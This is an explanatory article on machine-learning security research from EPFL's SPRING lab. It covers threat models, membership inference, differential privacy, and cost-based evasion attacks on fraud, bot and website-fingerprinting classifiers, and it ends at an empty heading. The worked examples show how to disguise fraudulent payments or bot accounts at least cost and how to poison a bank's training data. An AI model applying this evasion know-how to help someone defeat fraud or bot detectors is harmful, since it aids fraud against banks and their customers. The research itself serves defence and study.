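# Security and privacy research on machine learning from EPFL's SPRING lab

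## The SPRING lab and the security way of examining a machine-learning system

SPRING, short for Security and Privacy Engineering, is a computer security research group. Carmela Troncoso founded it at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, after her appointment there as a tenure-track assistant professor (EPFL, *Dr Carmela Troncoso named Tenure Track Assistant Professor*, 2017). She now directs it at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany. The group builds systems that reveal as little as possible about their users. It also attacks systems that others have built or recommended, to learn how much they reveal. Since 2018, many of these attacks have concerned machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases, such as deciding whether to let a payment through.

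The Max Planck Society's *Four women join Max Planck science leadership* includes Troncoso's move to Bochum among its 2025 appointments, and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy lists her department as "SPRING: Security and Privacy Engineering". The lab is also still active in Lausanne. Her EPFL staff-directory entry, *Carmela Troncoso*, listed five current doctoral students in September 2026. In August, SPRING Lab's *Semester Project and Thesis* (2026) advertised student places there, including a project on whether an eavesdropper can work out a person's question to a chatbot from the web traffic that the answer triggers. Outside machine learning, Troncoso helped create SwissCovid, the Swiss contact-tracing app.

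Four of her doctoral students did much of the machine-learning work. Bogdan Kulynych, who finished in 2023, worked on attacks that change a model's input and on the side effects of private training. Theresa Stadler (2024) tested synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. Klim Kireev (2025) studied attacks on models that take tables of data as input, and Mathilde Raynal, still a student in 2026, studied training shared among many participants. Seda Gürses and Rebekah Overdorf wrote with the lab about tools that let people resist a harmful system, and Flavio du Pin Calmon of Harvard wrote with it about the arbitrary decisions that private training can produce.

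### A threat model for a fraud detector

Levy's *Introduction to Security*, a set of lecture slides from Princeton, defines security as a statement that a system achieves some goal despite attacks by adversaries, and a threat model as the assumptions about what those adversaries can do. In SPRING's work, a threat model also covers who might attack or cause harm, what they want, what they know, and whom the analysis trusts. Nobody can say whether a system is secure until these things are specified. For example, a fraud detector that stops a thief with one stolen card may be useless against a gang with ten thousand.

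*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) gives the example of a bank's fraud detector. The detector flags as fraud a $267 Visa payment with a recipient email address at epfl.ch and a billing country of Italy. It accepts the same payment when only the email address differs, using gmail.com instead.

The detector is a classifier, a model that sorts each case into one of a few classes, here "fraud" and "not fraud". It receives the payment as a feature vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order. The amount is a single number, 267. The card type takes up two places, which hold (1, 0) for Visa and (0, 1) for MasterCard, and the email domain and the country are encoded the same way with more places. The model computes a score h(x) between 0 and 1 from this list, and the bank blocks the payment if the score is above a decision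 threshold, commonly 0.5. Suppose the original payment scores 0.62 and the gmail version 0.47. The scores differ only slightly, but the bank blocks the first payment and accepts the second, so an attacker only needs to bring the score below the threshold.

The fraudster wants a payment to clear. A different goal, such as getting a rival shop's customers blocked, would call for a different attack. Kireev and colleagues describe what he can do by pricing the changes he can make: $0.50 for the new email address, $14 for a UK billing country, and $20 for a MasterCard in place of the Visa. He cannot change the bank's own records. The analysis assumes that the bank, its staff and the computers running the model can be trusted, so its threat model excludes a clerk who sells a copy of the model, even though that threat may be real.

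Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it and can compute how each entry in the list moves the score. A black-box attacker can only submit payments and see which ones clear. NIST (2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks, treats white-box and black-box evasion separately. It also covers transferability, the tendency of an attack prepared against one model to work on another. Transferability narrows the gap between the two attackers, because a black-box fraudster can train a stand-in detector, attack it with full knowledge, and try the results on the bank.

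Security researchers then ask what the best attack within these limits would achieve. They pay much less attention to how often the system fails in ordinary use, because an adversary adapts. Suppose the detector misses one in a thousand of the variants that a fraudster could submit. That would be an excellent record for accidental errors, but a fraudster who can search through the variants will find one that passes and use it for every payment afterwards. Researchers also often assume the attacker has white-box knowledge, even though a real one may not. They do this because secrets leak, and a defence that depends on keeping the model secret then fails.

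Worst-case reasoning is useful only when it sets realistic limits on the attacker. Every system fails against an attacker who can do anything, so assuming one teaches nothing. Limits that don't match any real attacker can give precise results, but about the wrong threat. In his doctoral thesis, *Challenging the Assumptions*, Kulynych (2023) makes this second criticism of much of the research on attacking machine learning, which he finds is built around the geometry of inputs, even though real attackers have budgets.

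### Changing the input, changing the training data

The geometry came from work on images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model decides wrongly about it. The famous case is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after an alteration that people cannot see. To express "cannot see" in mathematics, researchers cap the size of the alteration with an Lp norm, one of a family of distances. For a list of changes x₁, …, x_d,

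‖x‖_p = (|x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p)^(1/p),

and for p = ∞ the norm is the largest single change. If an attacker alters one pixel by 3 and another by 4, the L1 distance is 7, the L2 distance is 5 and the L∞ distance is 4. The attack is then a search for the change that makes the model's error largest while the distance stays within a set budget. Behind the budget stands an assumption, that a change this small leaves the true content of the picture alone.

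The assumption does not hold for the payment. Swapping Visa for MasterCard changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. Swapping the email domain or changing Italy to the UK gives the same distance, though by the prices above the card costs forty times as much as the email address. In raw dollars, raising the amount from $267 to $269 is a distance of 2, longer than any of these swaps. An analyst can rescale the columns, but choosing the scales amounts to setting prices without stating them. Kireev and colleagues write that imperceptibility "implicitly defines threat model". In that threat model the adversary must fool a human eye, but nobody looks at the payment.

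Both the panda and the payment are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes an input at the time of use and leaves the model as it is. In a poisoning attack, he changes or adds training data, which alters the model the next time its owner retrains it. Against the bank, he might spend six months making small, legitimate payments to addresses at one obscure email domain. The bank's records would show that domain as safe, the next version of the detector would learn to treat it as safe, and the large fraudulent payments would follow. Evasion requires control over one's own payment, while poisoning requires patience and a way to get data into the bank's training set.

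### What a model gives away about its training data

If the bank sells its detector to smaller banks, the threat model changes. The attacker could now be a buyer, who has white-box access by contract and wants to learn about the people in the training records rather than get a payment through.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the data used to train a model or produce a data release. If a bank trained a model only on customers who had missed loan repayments, anyone who learns that Ana's record was in the training data learns that she missed repayments. The simplest attack relies on the tendency of models to fit the records they were trained on more closely than new ones. The attacker runs Ana's record through the model and guesses "member" if the error is unusually small. A common measure of success is the attacker's advantage, which is the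 share of members he correctly identifies minus the share of non-members he wrongly labels as members. An attacker who identifies 60 percent of members but mislabels 45 percent of non-members has an advantage of 15 points, while pure guessing has an advantage of zero.

In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record, such as Ana's age, postcode and type of card, and uses the model or the release to guess a missing part, such as her income. Measuring it takes more care, because some guesses succeed without any leak. If nearly everyone in a postcode is rich, an attacker can guess that Ana is rich from data that never included her. A fair test therefore compares his guess with the one he could have made without Ana's record in the data.

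An attack of either sort can only show that a leak is at least so large. If it fails, a cleverer attacker may still succeed. Differential privacy works from the other side and sets a ceiling that holds for every attacker, including those nobody has thought of. It is a property of the procedure that produces the model, and the procedure has to involve chance. In the form that Kulynych uses, a randomised training procedure T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in at most one record, and for any set V of possible resulting models,

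Pr[T(S) ∈ V] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(S′) ∈ V] + δ.

Adding or removing one person's record can thus raise or lower the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε (e is about 2.718, and ε is epsilon), apart from a small allowance δ, which is zero in the strictest version. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor is at most about 2.7. Suppose that without Ana's record, training would have a 10 percent chance of producing a detector that blocks her next payment. With her record, the chance must be between about 3.7 and 27 percent.

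The same inequality limits membership inference. At epsilon = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members can correctly identify at most 2.7 percent of members. If he started with even odds that Ana was in the data, he can become at most 73 percent sure. At epsilon = 5, the permitted ratio is 148 and he can become more than 99 percent sure, so a claim that a product "uses differential privacy" means little without the value of epsilon.

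Training programs usually obtain the guarantee by limiting how much any one record can change the model at each step, then adding random noise. The guarantee holds whatever anyone later does with the finished model, as long as they do not use the original records again. It does not hide facts about the population, so a private model may still reveal that customers in Ana's postcode are rich, because it would have revealed that without her record.

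### Promises, and who could break them

SPRING's machine-learning papers tend to take a promise that people make for a technology, specify who could break it and what that person would know, and then measure or prove how far the promise holds. *On the fundamental limits of privacy-enhancing technologies* (2024), by Theresa Stadler, does this for three technologies: synthetic data, which is supposed to make records safe to publish; least-privilege learning, which is supposed to pass on a digest of someone's data that serves one task and reveals nothing else; and contact tracing by phone. In each case she found a trade-off or a risk that no design could remove. Her conclusion that some risks of contact tracing come with its core function is notable because the lab had helped to build such a system.

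Other members of the lab have reached similar verdicts. In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) tested the claim that people who train a model together are safer without a central server, and found no security advantage. In a talk on collaborative training, Pasquini asks whether the privacy tools in this area make it more private and replies, "Typically, it doesn't!" This needs some discounting as a general rule, because researchers who look for broken promises choose the doubtful ones, and the failures they find are a poor estimate of how often privacy technology fails. A working attack is still hard evidence about the particular system it targets.

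The adversary differs from paper to paper. In the fraud studies, the adversary is a criminal and the bank is the good party. When the lab tests synthetic data, it trusts the hospital or statistics office that holds the real records and distrusts whoever receives the synthetic ones. In decentralised training, the attacker is a fellow participant. In the work with Gürses and Overdorf, the system's owner causes the harm. The trained model itself is not the adversary in any of these cases, though that possibility occupies much of the research on AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers, users or society intend.

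This last change of roles alters the meaning of an attack. Suppose the detector blocks an honest customer's $267 payment because of her email address, and the payment clears when she switches to gmail.com. A fraudster could make the same change, and the same algorithm could find it for either of them. Kulynych argues in *Building Provably Reliable, Safe, and Secure AI*, a research statement he wrote at Lausanne University Hospital, that techniques the field regards as attacks can be legitimate ways to contest an unfair decision. He adds that most existing tools are poorly suited to this use. They look for the change with the smallest L2 distance, but a loan applicant cannot become younger and may need years to build up a credit history.

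## Finding the cheapest way to change a classifier's decision

A search for ways to change a classifier's decision helps a loan applicant or a fraudster with a stolen card only if it considers changes they can make. The applicant cannot become younger, for example. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) built such a search in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*. Given a model, an input and a cost for each possible change, their method looks for the cheapest series of changes that flips the decision. For some models, it also provides a proof that no cheaper series exists.

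### Why image attacks fail on payments and accounts

Attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the model's score changes as each input value increases. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that moves the score the way he wants. The result is still a picture, because a pixel can take almost any brightness. The same procedure applied to the bank's card field turns (1, 0), the code for Visa, into something like (0.94, 0.05), which is not the code for any card. Rounding to the nearest valid code just returns it to Visa.

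Kulynych and colleagues describe the same problem for malware and text. A small change to the bytes of a malicious program can leave a file that no longer runs, and a small change to the numbers that represent an email can produce numbers that match no plausible sentence. In both cases the attacker has an input that fools the model but that he cannot use. A guarantee that no change smaller than 0.3 flips a decision is also a poor measure of how much work a real attacker faces, because it covers many inputs that cannot exist.

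### The transformation graph

The method represents what the attacker can do as a transformation graph, whose points are feasible inputs and whose links are allowed changes, each with a cost. Links may run one way only. For example, it is easy to pay people to write more tweets for an account but harder to get old ones deleted. The cost of a series of changes is the sum of their individual costs. The minimal adversarial cost of an input is the cost of the cheapest route from it to any input that the model classifies as the attacker wants. The attacker may also require a minimum confidence, such as a detector being at least 75 percent confident that an account is human, which only changes which inputs count as goals.

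The graph does not depend on the model, so the same graph works against a linear model or a neural network, whether the attacker knows the model's weights or can only send it queries. The graph also removes the need to cap the size of the change. A cap keeps an altered photograph recognizable, but a bot account is still a bot however much its owner changes the profile.

Finding the cheapest route through a network is an old problem with standard solutions. One of them, best-first search, keeps a list of points it has reached but not yet explored, each with a score. It repeatedly takes the point with the lowest score and stops if that point is a goal. Otherwise it adds every point it can reach from there with one allowed change, and updates a point's score whenever it finds a cheaper way to get there.

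Write g(v) for the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to the point v. Uniform-cost search uses g(v) as the score. It spreads out evenly in every direction, so the first goal it takes from the list is a cheapest one, but it spends much of its effort on accounts that look even more like bots than the original. A* search (pronounced "A star") uses the score

g(v) + h(v),

where h(v) is an estimate of the cost still to go. A summary table by Kulynych and colleagues lists the A* score as the cost of the last step plus the estimate. This is an abbreviation, because the guarantee needs the whole cost since the start.

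A* returns a cheapest goal as long as h is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose the program takes a goal that costs C from its list, although a cheaper route to some goal exists. Some point on that route must still be on the list. Its cost so far plus its estimated remaining cost is less than C, so the program would have taken that point first.

### An estimate that never overshoots

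Kulynych and colleagues get an admissible estimate by imagining an attacker with more freedom than the real one. Let r(x) be the straight-line distance from an input x to the nearest point where the decision flips, for an attacker who could submit any list of numbers at all. For a linear model, which computes f(x) = w·x + b from a list of weights w and a constant b and decides by the sign of f, this distance has a simple formula:

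r(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖*.

The dual norm ‖w‖* depends on how the analyst measures the attacker's changes. If they are measured by L1 distance, it is the largest absolute weight; if by L2 distance, it is the L2 length of w. By Hölder's inequality, |w·Δ| is at most ‖w‖*·‖Δ‖. A change Δ that reaches the boundary must move the score by |f(x)|, so ‖Δ‖ is at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖*. In the L1 case, the attacker can reach this minimum by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight.

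Now suppose that each link in the graph costs the distance between its two ends, in the same norm. A real route from x to a successful input x* passes through points v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₙ, and the triangle inequality gives

‖x − v₁‖ + ‖v₁ − v₂‖ + … + ‖vₙ − x*‖ ≥ ‖x − x*‖ ≥ r(x).

The left side is the attacker's cost to reach x*. The middle is the direct distance to x*, and no path can be shorter than that. The right side is the distance to the nearest point where the decision flips, whether or not that point is feasible, so it cannot be larger than the distance to x*. The estimate r(x) therefore never exceeds the true remaining cost. The proof works for any norm, including weighted norms that make some features cost more to change than others. It also holds when links are removed, because removing a link cannot lower the minimum cost.

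To illustrate the search, suppose a toy bot detector scores an account as f = 2.5 − a − 0.5r, where a is the number of days the attacker adds to the account's age and r is the number of replies he adds. Either can be negative. The detector classifies the account as a bot when f is above 0, and each unit step has a cost of 1. The largest weight is 1, so the starting estimate is 2.5 / 1 = 2.5.

A* explores the start and finds four neighbours. Adding a day lowers f to 1.5, for a score of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Adding a reply lowers f to 2, for a score of 1 + 2 = 3, and the two backward moves score 4.5 and 4. A* therefore explores the account with one extra day, then the account with two, which also scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. From there, adding a third day lowers f to −0.5, and adding a reply lowers it to exactly 0. Both are goals with a total cost of 3, and nothing left on the list scores lower, so the minimum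 is 3. The estimate of 2.5 was too low only because the attacker cannot take half a step. A* explored three accounts, while uniform-cost search would have explored all 13 accounts within two steps of the start before it could stop.

Exact search can still take too long, and weighted A* gives up some of the guarantee for speed. It multiplies h by a weight k greater than 1, so the program favours points that look close to the boundary. The goal it returns has a cost of at most k·c*, where c* is the minimum cost. This is because some point on the minimum-cost route is always on the list, and its score g + k·h is at most k·(g + h), which is at most k·c*. The program takes a goal only when the goal's cost is no higher than that score.

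### How large the search gets

Kulynych and colleagues motivate A* with a two-feature example, but their bound on the size of the graph is far too high. Each account has four neighbours and they allow up to 30 steps, so they bound the number of accounts by 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, which would take 36 years to explore at a billion a second. 4³⁰ is the number of sequences of 30 moves, many of which end at the same account. If each feature can move up to 30 steps either way, there are only 61 × 61 = 3,721 distinct accounts, which any computer can search almost instantly.

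The number of possible combinations grows mainly with the number of features. The experiment with Twitter accounts uses 11 numeric features, each divided into 20 ranges, or "buckets", which gives 20¹¹, or about 205 trillion, combinations. Six on-or-off entries for the apps an account uses multiply this by 64, to about 13 quadrillion. A program that explored a million accounts a second would need more than 400 years to visit them all.

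### The Twitter-bot test

The data came from an earlier study whose annotators had labelled Twitter accounts from April 2016 as bots or humans. Kulynych and colleagues report results for the 1,289 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. They trained a logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, on 1,160 of these accounts. It classified 88 percent of the other 129 correctly, against a baseline of 65 percent, and flagged 41 of them as bots. The attack started from these 41 accounts.

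One step in the graph moves one feature up or down a bucket, or adds or removes one app. Each step turns one entry of the feature list off and another on, which is an L1 distance of 2, so the number of changes is half the length of the route. Moving a feature five buckets adds 10 to the route's length, although the L1 distance between the first and last lists is only 2. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to make the detector classify a bot as human, and 3.9 were enough for it to do so with 75 percent confidence. In one case, dropping one of three kinds of app and moving the count of favourites up one bucket raised the detector's estimated probability of a human from 12 to 54 percent.

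The minimal costs were up to 26 times the continuous distance r(x) in the basic attack and up to 486 times in the 75 percent attack. A typical gap is nearer a factor of two, since the L1 distance to the boundary averaged 2.18 on this data and the average route cost was about 4.4. The largest ratios probably belong to accounts close to the boundary, where the distance is almost zero but the attacker still has to make one whole change. Similar gaps appear in language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each into a list of numbers. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which proves facts about altered neural networks, reports that the smallest swap of one token for another moves the model's internal numbers about 324 times as far as its guarantee covers.

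A* explored up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search, though the Python implementation sometimes took longer to run. The benefit depends on the estimate of the remaining cost being large compared with the cost of a step. With L2 and L∞ costs, the estimates averaged 0.52 and 0.059, against steps of 1.41 and 1, and A* was hardly better than uniform-cost search. Multiplying the estimate by 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude. In the basic attack, this weighted search found the minimum every time, even with a weight of 10, and in the 75 percent attack its worst result cost 1.2 times the minimum. Hill climbing, which keeps only the best point at each stage and cannot go back, did about as well but offers no guarantee.

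Proof that a route is the cheapest is more useful to a defender than to an attacker. An attacker can use a low-cost route even if a slightly cheaper one exists, but a defender who wants to state a minimum cost of evasion has to rule out anything cheaper.

Kulynych and colleagues tried the altered accounts on four other models they had trained on the same data, to see whether an attacker without access to the original model could use these results.

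| Model | Accuracy | Fooled by basic attack | Fooled by 75% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 2,000 and 500 units | 80% | 49% | 84% |
| Neural network, 20 and 10 units | 83% | 38% | 95% |
| Boosted decision trees | 87% | 74% | 95% |
| Support vector machine | 88% | 73% | 100% |

The cheapest account that barely passes one model often exploits a quirk of that model. A more thoroughly disguised account looks like the human accounts in the training data and tends to pass the other models too. The test used only 41 accounts, so each one changes the result by more than two percentage points, and small differences in the table mean little.

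Counting changes treats every change as equally hard, but some of the attacks with the fewest changes would be awkward to carry out. One of the printed examples moves an account into an older age bucket, which could mean waiting up to three months. The graph also treats the list of apps and the total number of apps as separate features, so an attack can change one without the other, whether or not a real account could look like that. An attack is therefore provably minimal only within the graph chosen for the search.

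A second version of the experiment measured the attacker's cost in dollars, using the prices that online services charged at the time, about $2 for a tweet or reply and about $0.025 for a like or retweet. The attacker could therefore only increase these four features. Under these limits, an evading account existed for 70 percent of the bots, at an average cost of $35.7 and a range from $0.02 to $281.6. When the detector had to be 75 percent confident that the account was human, one existed for only 19 percent, at an average cost of $57.6. The two averages cover different accounts, and the second is based on about eight. Bots that the detector was more than about 80 percent sure of mostly could not evade it. The dollar figures are lower bounds because they include only the cost of reaching the near edge of each bucket.

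These numbers are more useful to a bank or a social network than a distance. Kulynych and colleagues did not derive an estimate for the dollar version, so they ran uniform-cost search on it. Later work from the lab on payment fraud used an inexact greedy search that weighs the attacker's costs against his profit.

### When the classifier is the adversary

The same search can also protect people from a classifier. The Tor network hides which websites a person visits by passing encrypted traffic through several relays. An observer on the line cannot read the traffic but can see how many packets go each way and in what order, and each website leaves a fairly characteristic pattern. In website fingerprinting, the observer, who might be a government censor, trains a classifier on these patterns to guess whether someone is visiting a site on a watch list. A user can defend against this attack by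 fooling the classifier.

Kulynych and colleagues took 18,004 Tor visits, half to 90 websites censored in China, the UK or Saudi Arabia and half to 5,000 other popular sites. They trained an existing fingerprinting classifier, a support vector machine, which told the two groups apart with 97.8 percent accuracy. The user cannot remove packets without breaking the page, so each link in her graph adds one dummy packet, in either direction, between two existing ones, and has a weight of 1. The triangle-inequality estimate does not carry over to the classifier's features, which involve interpolation, so the researchers used hill climbing guided only by the classifier's score.

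The method worked on all 577 recordings tested, taking an average of 0.8 seconds each. The recordings averaged 1,750 packets, and the defence added an average of 12 dummy packets and never more than 52. Four existing defences added as many as about 3,000, and all except the most wasteful, BuFLO, hid only 70 to 80 percent of the visits. More padding did not reliably help, as some visits stayed recognisable after hundreds of extra packets.

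The comparison favours the new method, which tailors its packets to one known classifier that it can query at will. It also sees the complete recording before choosing where to put them, while a real user has to pad a page as it loads. The older defences try to obscure the patterns for observers in general. An observer who retrained on the altered traffic might recognise it again, but the experiments did not cover this case or the stronger deep-learning classifiers that already existed in 2018. Twelve packets is also only an upper bound on the minimum, since hill climbing cannot rule out a solution with fewer packets. Still, the result gives designers of defences a target, because any defence that needs thousands of packets against this classifier is inefficient.

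### Other routes to an exact answer

The 2018 guarantee needs a computable distance to the boundary, and for most models there is no known formula for it that is fast to compute. For a support vector machine with a curved boundary, Kulynych and colleagues replaced w with the local gradient. That estimate can exceed the true distance, so the proof no longer holds. All the attacks found with it were minimal when they checked them against uniform-cost search, but computing the estimate took as much time as it saved unless they also used a weight above 2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, describes exact verification as particularly hard and says current work therefore focuses on incomplete methods, which can fail to give an answer.

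Boosted trees and random forests, which are common in security, allow an exact answer without a distance formula. Such a model adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts the input through a series of threshold tests (is the amount below 200?) down to a leaf that holds a number. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) turned evasion into an integer program with a 0-or-1 variable for every test and a variable for every leaf. Constraints keep the tests consistent, make exactly one leaf active in each tree, and force the sum of the active leaves' values across the decision threshold. Another constraint limits a field such as the card type to exactly one value. A standard solver then minimises the cost of the change.

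Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every model would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems believed to have none. Their solver could still handle ordinary models. On the task of telling handwritten 2s from 6s, their tree models misclassified at most 0.25 percent of test images, yet could be fooled by smaller changes than any other kind of model in the comparison. They then retrained the boosted trees on more than 11 million evading images that changed at most 28 pixels. After a day, the solver had still not finished on the hardened model. But hardening against attacks that change few pixels made the model easier to fool with small changes spread over many. As with the Twitter accounts, a model's robustness depends on how the cost of a change is measured.

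The integer program assumes that the attacker's total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. A transformation graph can also represent costs that depend on combinations of changes, such as a billing country that costs less to change once the card has changed, but the search then needs an estimate of the remaining cost designed for that graph. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) combined the two approaches by running A* over a different graph. Each node is a partial choice of leaves, one from each tree considered so far. Its score is the sum of those leaves' values plus the highest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree, so it is never below the true maximum reachable from that node. If the search stops early, the highest score among the unexplored nodes is still a valid upper bound on the model's output. *Faster Repeated Evasion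 Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) credits this graph search with being faster than the integer program.

For text, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, studied a related problem with a fixed budget, in which an attacker chooses which m words to replace to push the classifier furthest. This is also NP-hard in general. They showed that for some models the benefit of replacing words is submodular, which means that a replacement helps less the more words the attacker has already replaced. Picking the best replacement one at a time then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the best possible score. Their theorems need strong conditions, such as a recurrent network with a single hidden unit. The attack cut the accuracy of a recurrent model with 512 hidden units on fake news from 93.3 to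 16.5 percent, but the theorems do not explain that result. Reaching 63 percent of the best score may also leave the decision unchanged, so a defender cannot use the guarantee to determine how many words an attacker must replace to evade the classifier.

### Guarantees for discrete inputs since 2025

Since 2025, work on discrete inputs has mostly sought certificates, which are proofs that no change up to a given size flips a decision. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), two of whom worked in another EPFL lab, does this for text classifiers and single-character insertions, deletions and replacements. The method computes a limit on how far one edit can move the model's margin, which is the chosen class's lead over the runner-up. Dividing the margin by this limit and rounding down gives a number of edits that provably cannot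 flip the decision. For the toy detector, 2.5 / 1 rounds down to two edits, which agrees with its minimum of three. On a set of news articles, 38.80 percent of the model's answers were correct and provably safe against one edit, and 13.93 percent against two. The method needs one pass through the model and ran four orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones. The certified number of edits is always below the number needed to flip the decision, so it could also serve as the A* estimate for such a classifier.

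Other certificates come from randomised smoothing, in which a program classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Inputs that differ by a few edits produce largely the same copies, so a few edits can change the vote only slightly. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies against edits by deleting words or characters at random, at a rate that depends on the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) looks for substitutes for such certificates that need less computation.

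Tables that mix numbers and categories, like the bank's payments, are harder. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers changes to both at once, and its tests include a linear model on census records. When the attacker could change only the numbers, the certificates reached a distance of 1.9 for over 30 percent of records. When the attacker could also change two categorical fields, none reached beyond 0.75. The certificate counts how many categorical fields change, so it treats a new email domain and a new card as equal changes. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) leaves a rigorous treatment of mixed features to future work. Its certificates reach a distance of at most 0.15, but an on-or-off flag must change by 0.5 before it rounds to the other value, so they don't protect against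 an intruder who flips a flag.

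## Measuring attacks on tabular data by cost and profit

In a 2023 paper on tabular data, such as a bank's payment records, Kireev and colleagues measured attacks by how much the attacker would have to spend. A certificate that counts a new email domain and a new card as equal changes does not help a bank work out that amount.

They object that "imperceptible" has no clear meaning in a table. Nobody can say whether sending a payment from an iPhone instead of an Android phone is a perceptible change, and a thief doesn't care as long as the payment clears. He may also make an obvious change, such as raising the amount from $200 to $2,000. An Lp limit excludes that attack from the analysis, although it would cost the bank more. They also object that standard defences treat every evasion as equally bad. A $2,000 fraud is worth ten times as much to the thief as a $200 one, so he will pay more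 to get it through.

### Three limits on the attacker

Kireev and colleagues keep the usual search for the altered input x′ that makes the model's error largest, but change the limit on it.

| Objective | Limit | Spending allowed on a $200 fraud | Spending allowed on a $2,000 fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lp-bounded | ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ B | no price, same distance for both | no price, same distance for both |
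| Cost-bounded | c(x, x′) ≤ B | $300 if B = $300 | $300 if B = $300 |
| Utility-bounded | c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ | $150 if τ = $50 | $1,950 if τ = $50 |

Here c(x, x′) is the adversarial cost, g(x) is the attacker's gain from a successful attack, and τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. Attack utility is g(x) − c(x, x′), so requiring a profit of at least τ is the same as limiting the cost to g(x) − τ. The total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each column, and a change in one direction may cost more than the reverse. Kireev and colleagues require only that the attacker could really produce the altered record, whereas image researchers require an altered input to keep its true class.

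The last two rows of the table show the problem with a single budget. Suppose the bank hardens its detector against every disguise that costs up to $300. For the $200 fraud, half of that protection is unnecessary, because the thief would never buy a disguise costing between $150 and $300. The $2,000 fraud is still exposed to disguises costing between $300 and $1,950, and a $500 one would earn the thief $1,500. The unnecessary protection also makes honest customers harder to recognise, because the detector must stop relying on any column that $300 can change, and some of those columns help to identify them.

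### A greedy attack

The attack searches the transformation graph, but gives up the proof that its answer is the cheapest. From the current record, the program lists every feasible record that differs in one column, drops those that would exceed the spending limit, and scores the rest by

(fall in the model's fraud score) / (cost of the change).

The search moves to the record with the highest value and repeats until the payment passes, keeping one candidate at each stage (a beam size of one). Kireev and colleagues call it Universal Greedy because it serves both cost-bounded and utility-bounded attackers. The attacker needs to see the model's score for each record he tries, but not the model's internals.

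Suppose a payment scores 0.80 and must get below 0.50. A new email address costs $0.50 and lowers the score by 0.15, or 0.30 per dollar. A new card costs $20 and lowers it by 0.32, or 0.016 per dollar. The greedy program buys the email address first, which lowers the score only to 0.65, and then buys the card, for a total of $20.50. The card alone would have lowered the score to 0.48, so the program spent $0.50 more than necessary.

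The greedy attack usually cost little more than the minimum found by uniform-cost search. Against TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, it cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all the models, the average was 1.8 times the minimum and the median was exactly the minimum, with a few outliers above 100 times. The greedy attack also succeeded more often and cost less than a gradient attack that Kireev and colleagues had adapted to prices and categories.

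They chose the beam size, which is the number of candidates the search keeps, by experiment. On card payments with a limit of $10 or $30, keeping 10 or 100 candidates instead of one changed the success rate by less than a percentage point and took much longer. With no spending limit, the single-candidate search succeeded 68 percent of the time and the wider ones 56 percent. A wider search should not do worse, so the wider ones perhaps reached the limit on the number of steps.

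### Training against priced attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks the current model at each training step and then trains it on the altered records with their correct labels. Graph search is too slow for this because it can take seconds per record, and training needs many thousands of altered records. Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the set of records the attacker can afford with a larger, smoother set on which a gradient method works.

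The researchers let a category take fractional values, so that a payment can be 60 percent Visa and 40 percent MasterCard. The relaxed cost of changing a category is the price of the cheapest available change to that column times half the L1 distance between the old and new codes. If the cheapest new email domain costs $0.20, a complete swap has an L1 distance of 2 and costs $0.20, while a half swap costs $0.10. Numeric columns have one price per unit for increases and another for decreases. The relaxed cost is never above the real one, so the enlarged set of attacks includes every real attack the thief can afford, along with many impossible ones.

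The result is a weighted L1 ball, the set of points whose priced changes add up to no more than the budget. Projected gradient descent can search it quickly by taking a step in the direction that raises the model's error, moving the result back to the nearest point inside the ball, and repeating, here 20 times per record. The cost-bounded defence gives every record the same budget. The utility-bounded defence gives record x a budget of g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative, so training concentrates on the records that would be most profitable to attack.

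The method can handle costs that are not proportional to the change in a feature if transforming the feature makes them proportional. For home loans, Kireev and colleagues model a real practice in which a borrower with a poor credit score pays someone with a good one to share a credit line. They assume that each deal costs $10,000 and halves the gap between the score and its maximum of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. The cost is then proportional to the change in the logarithm of the gap.

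### What the attacks earned and what the defences cost

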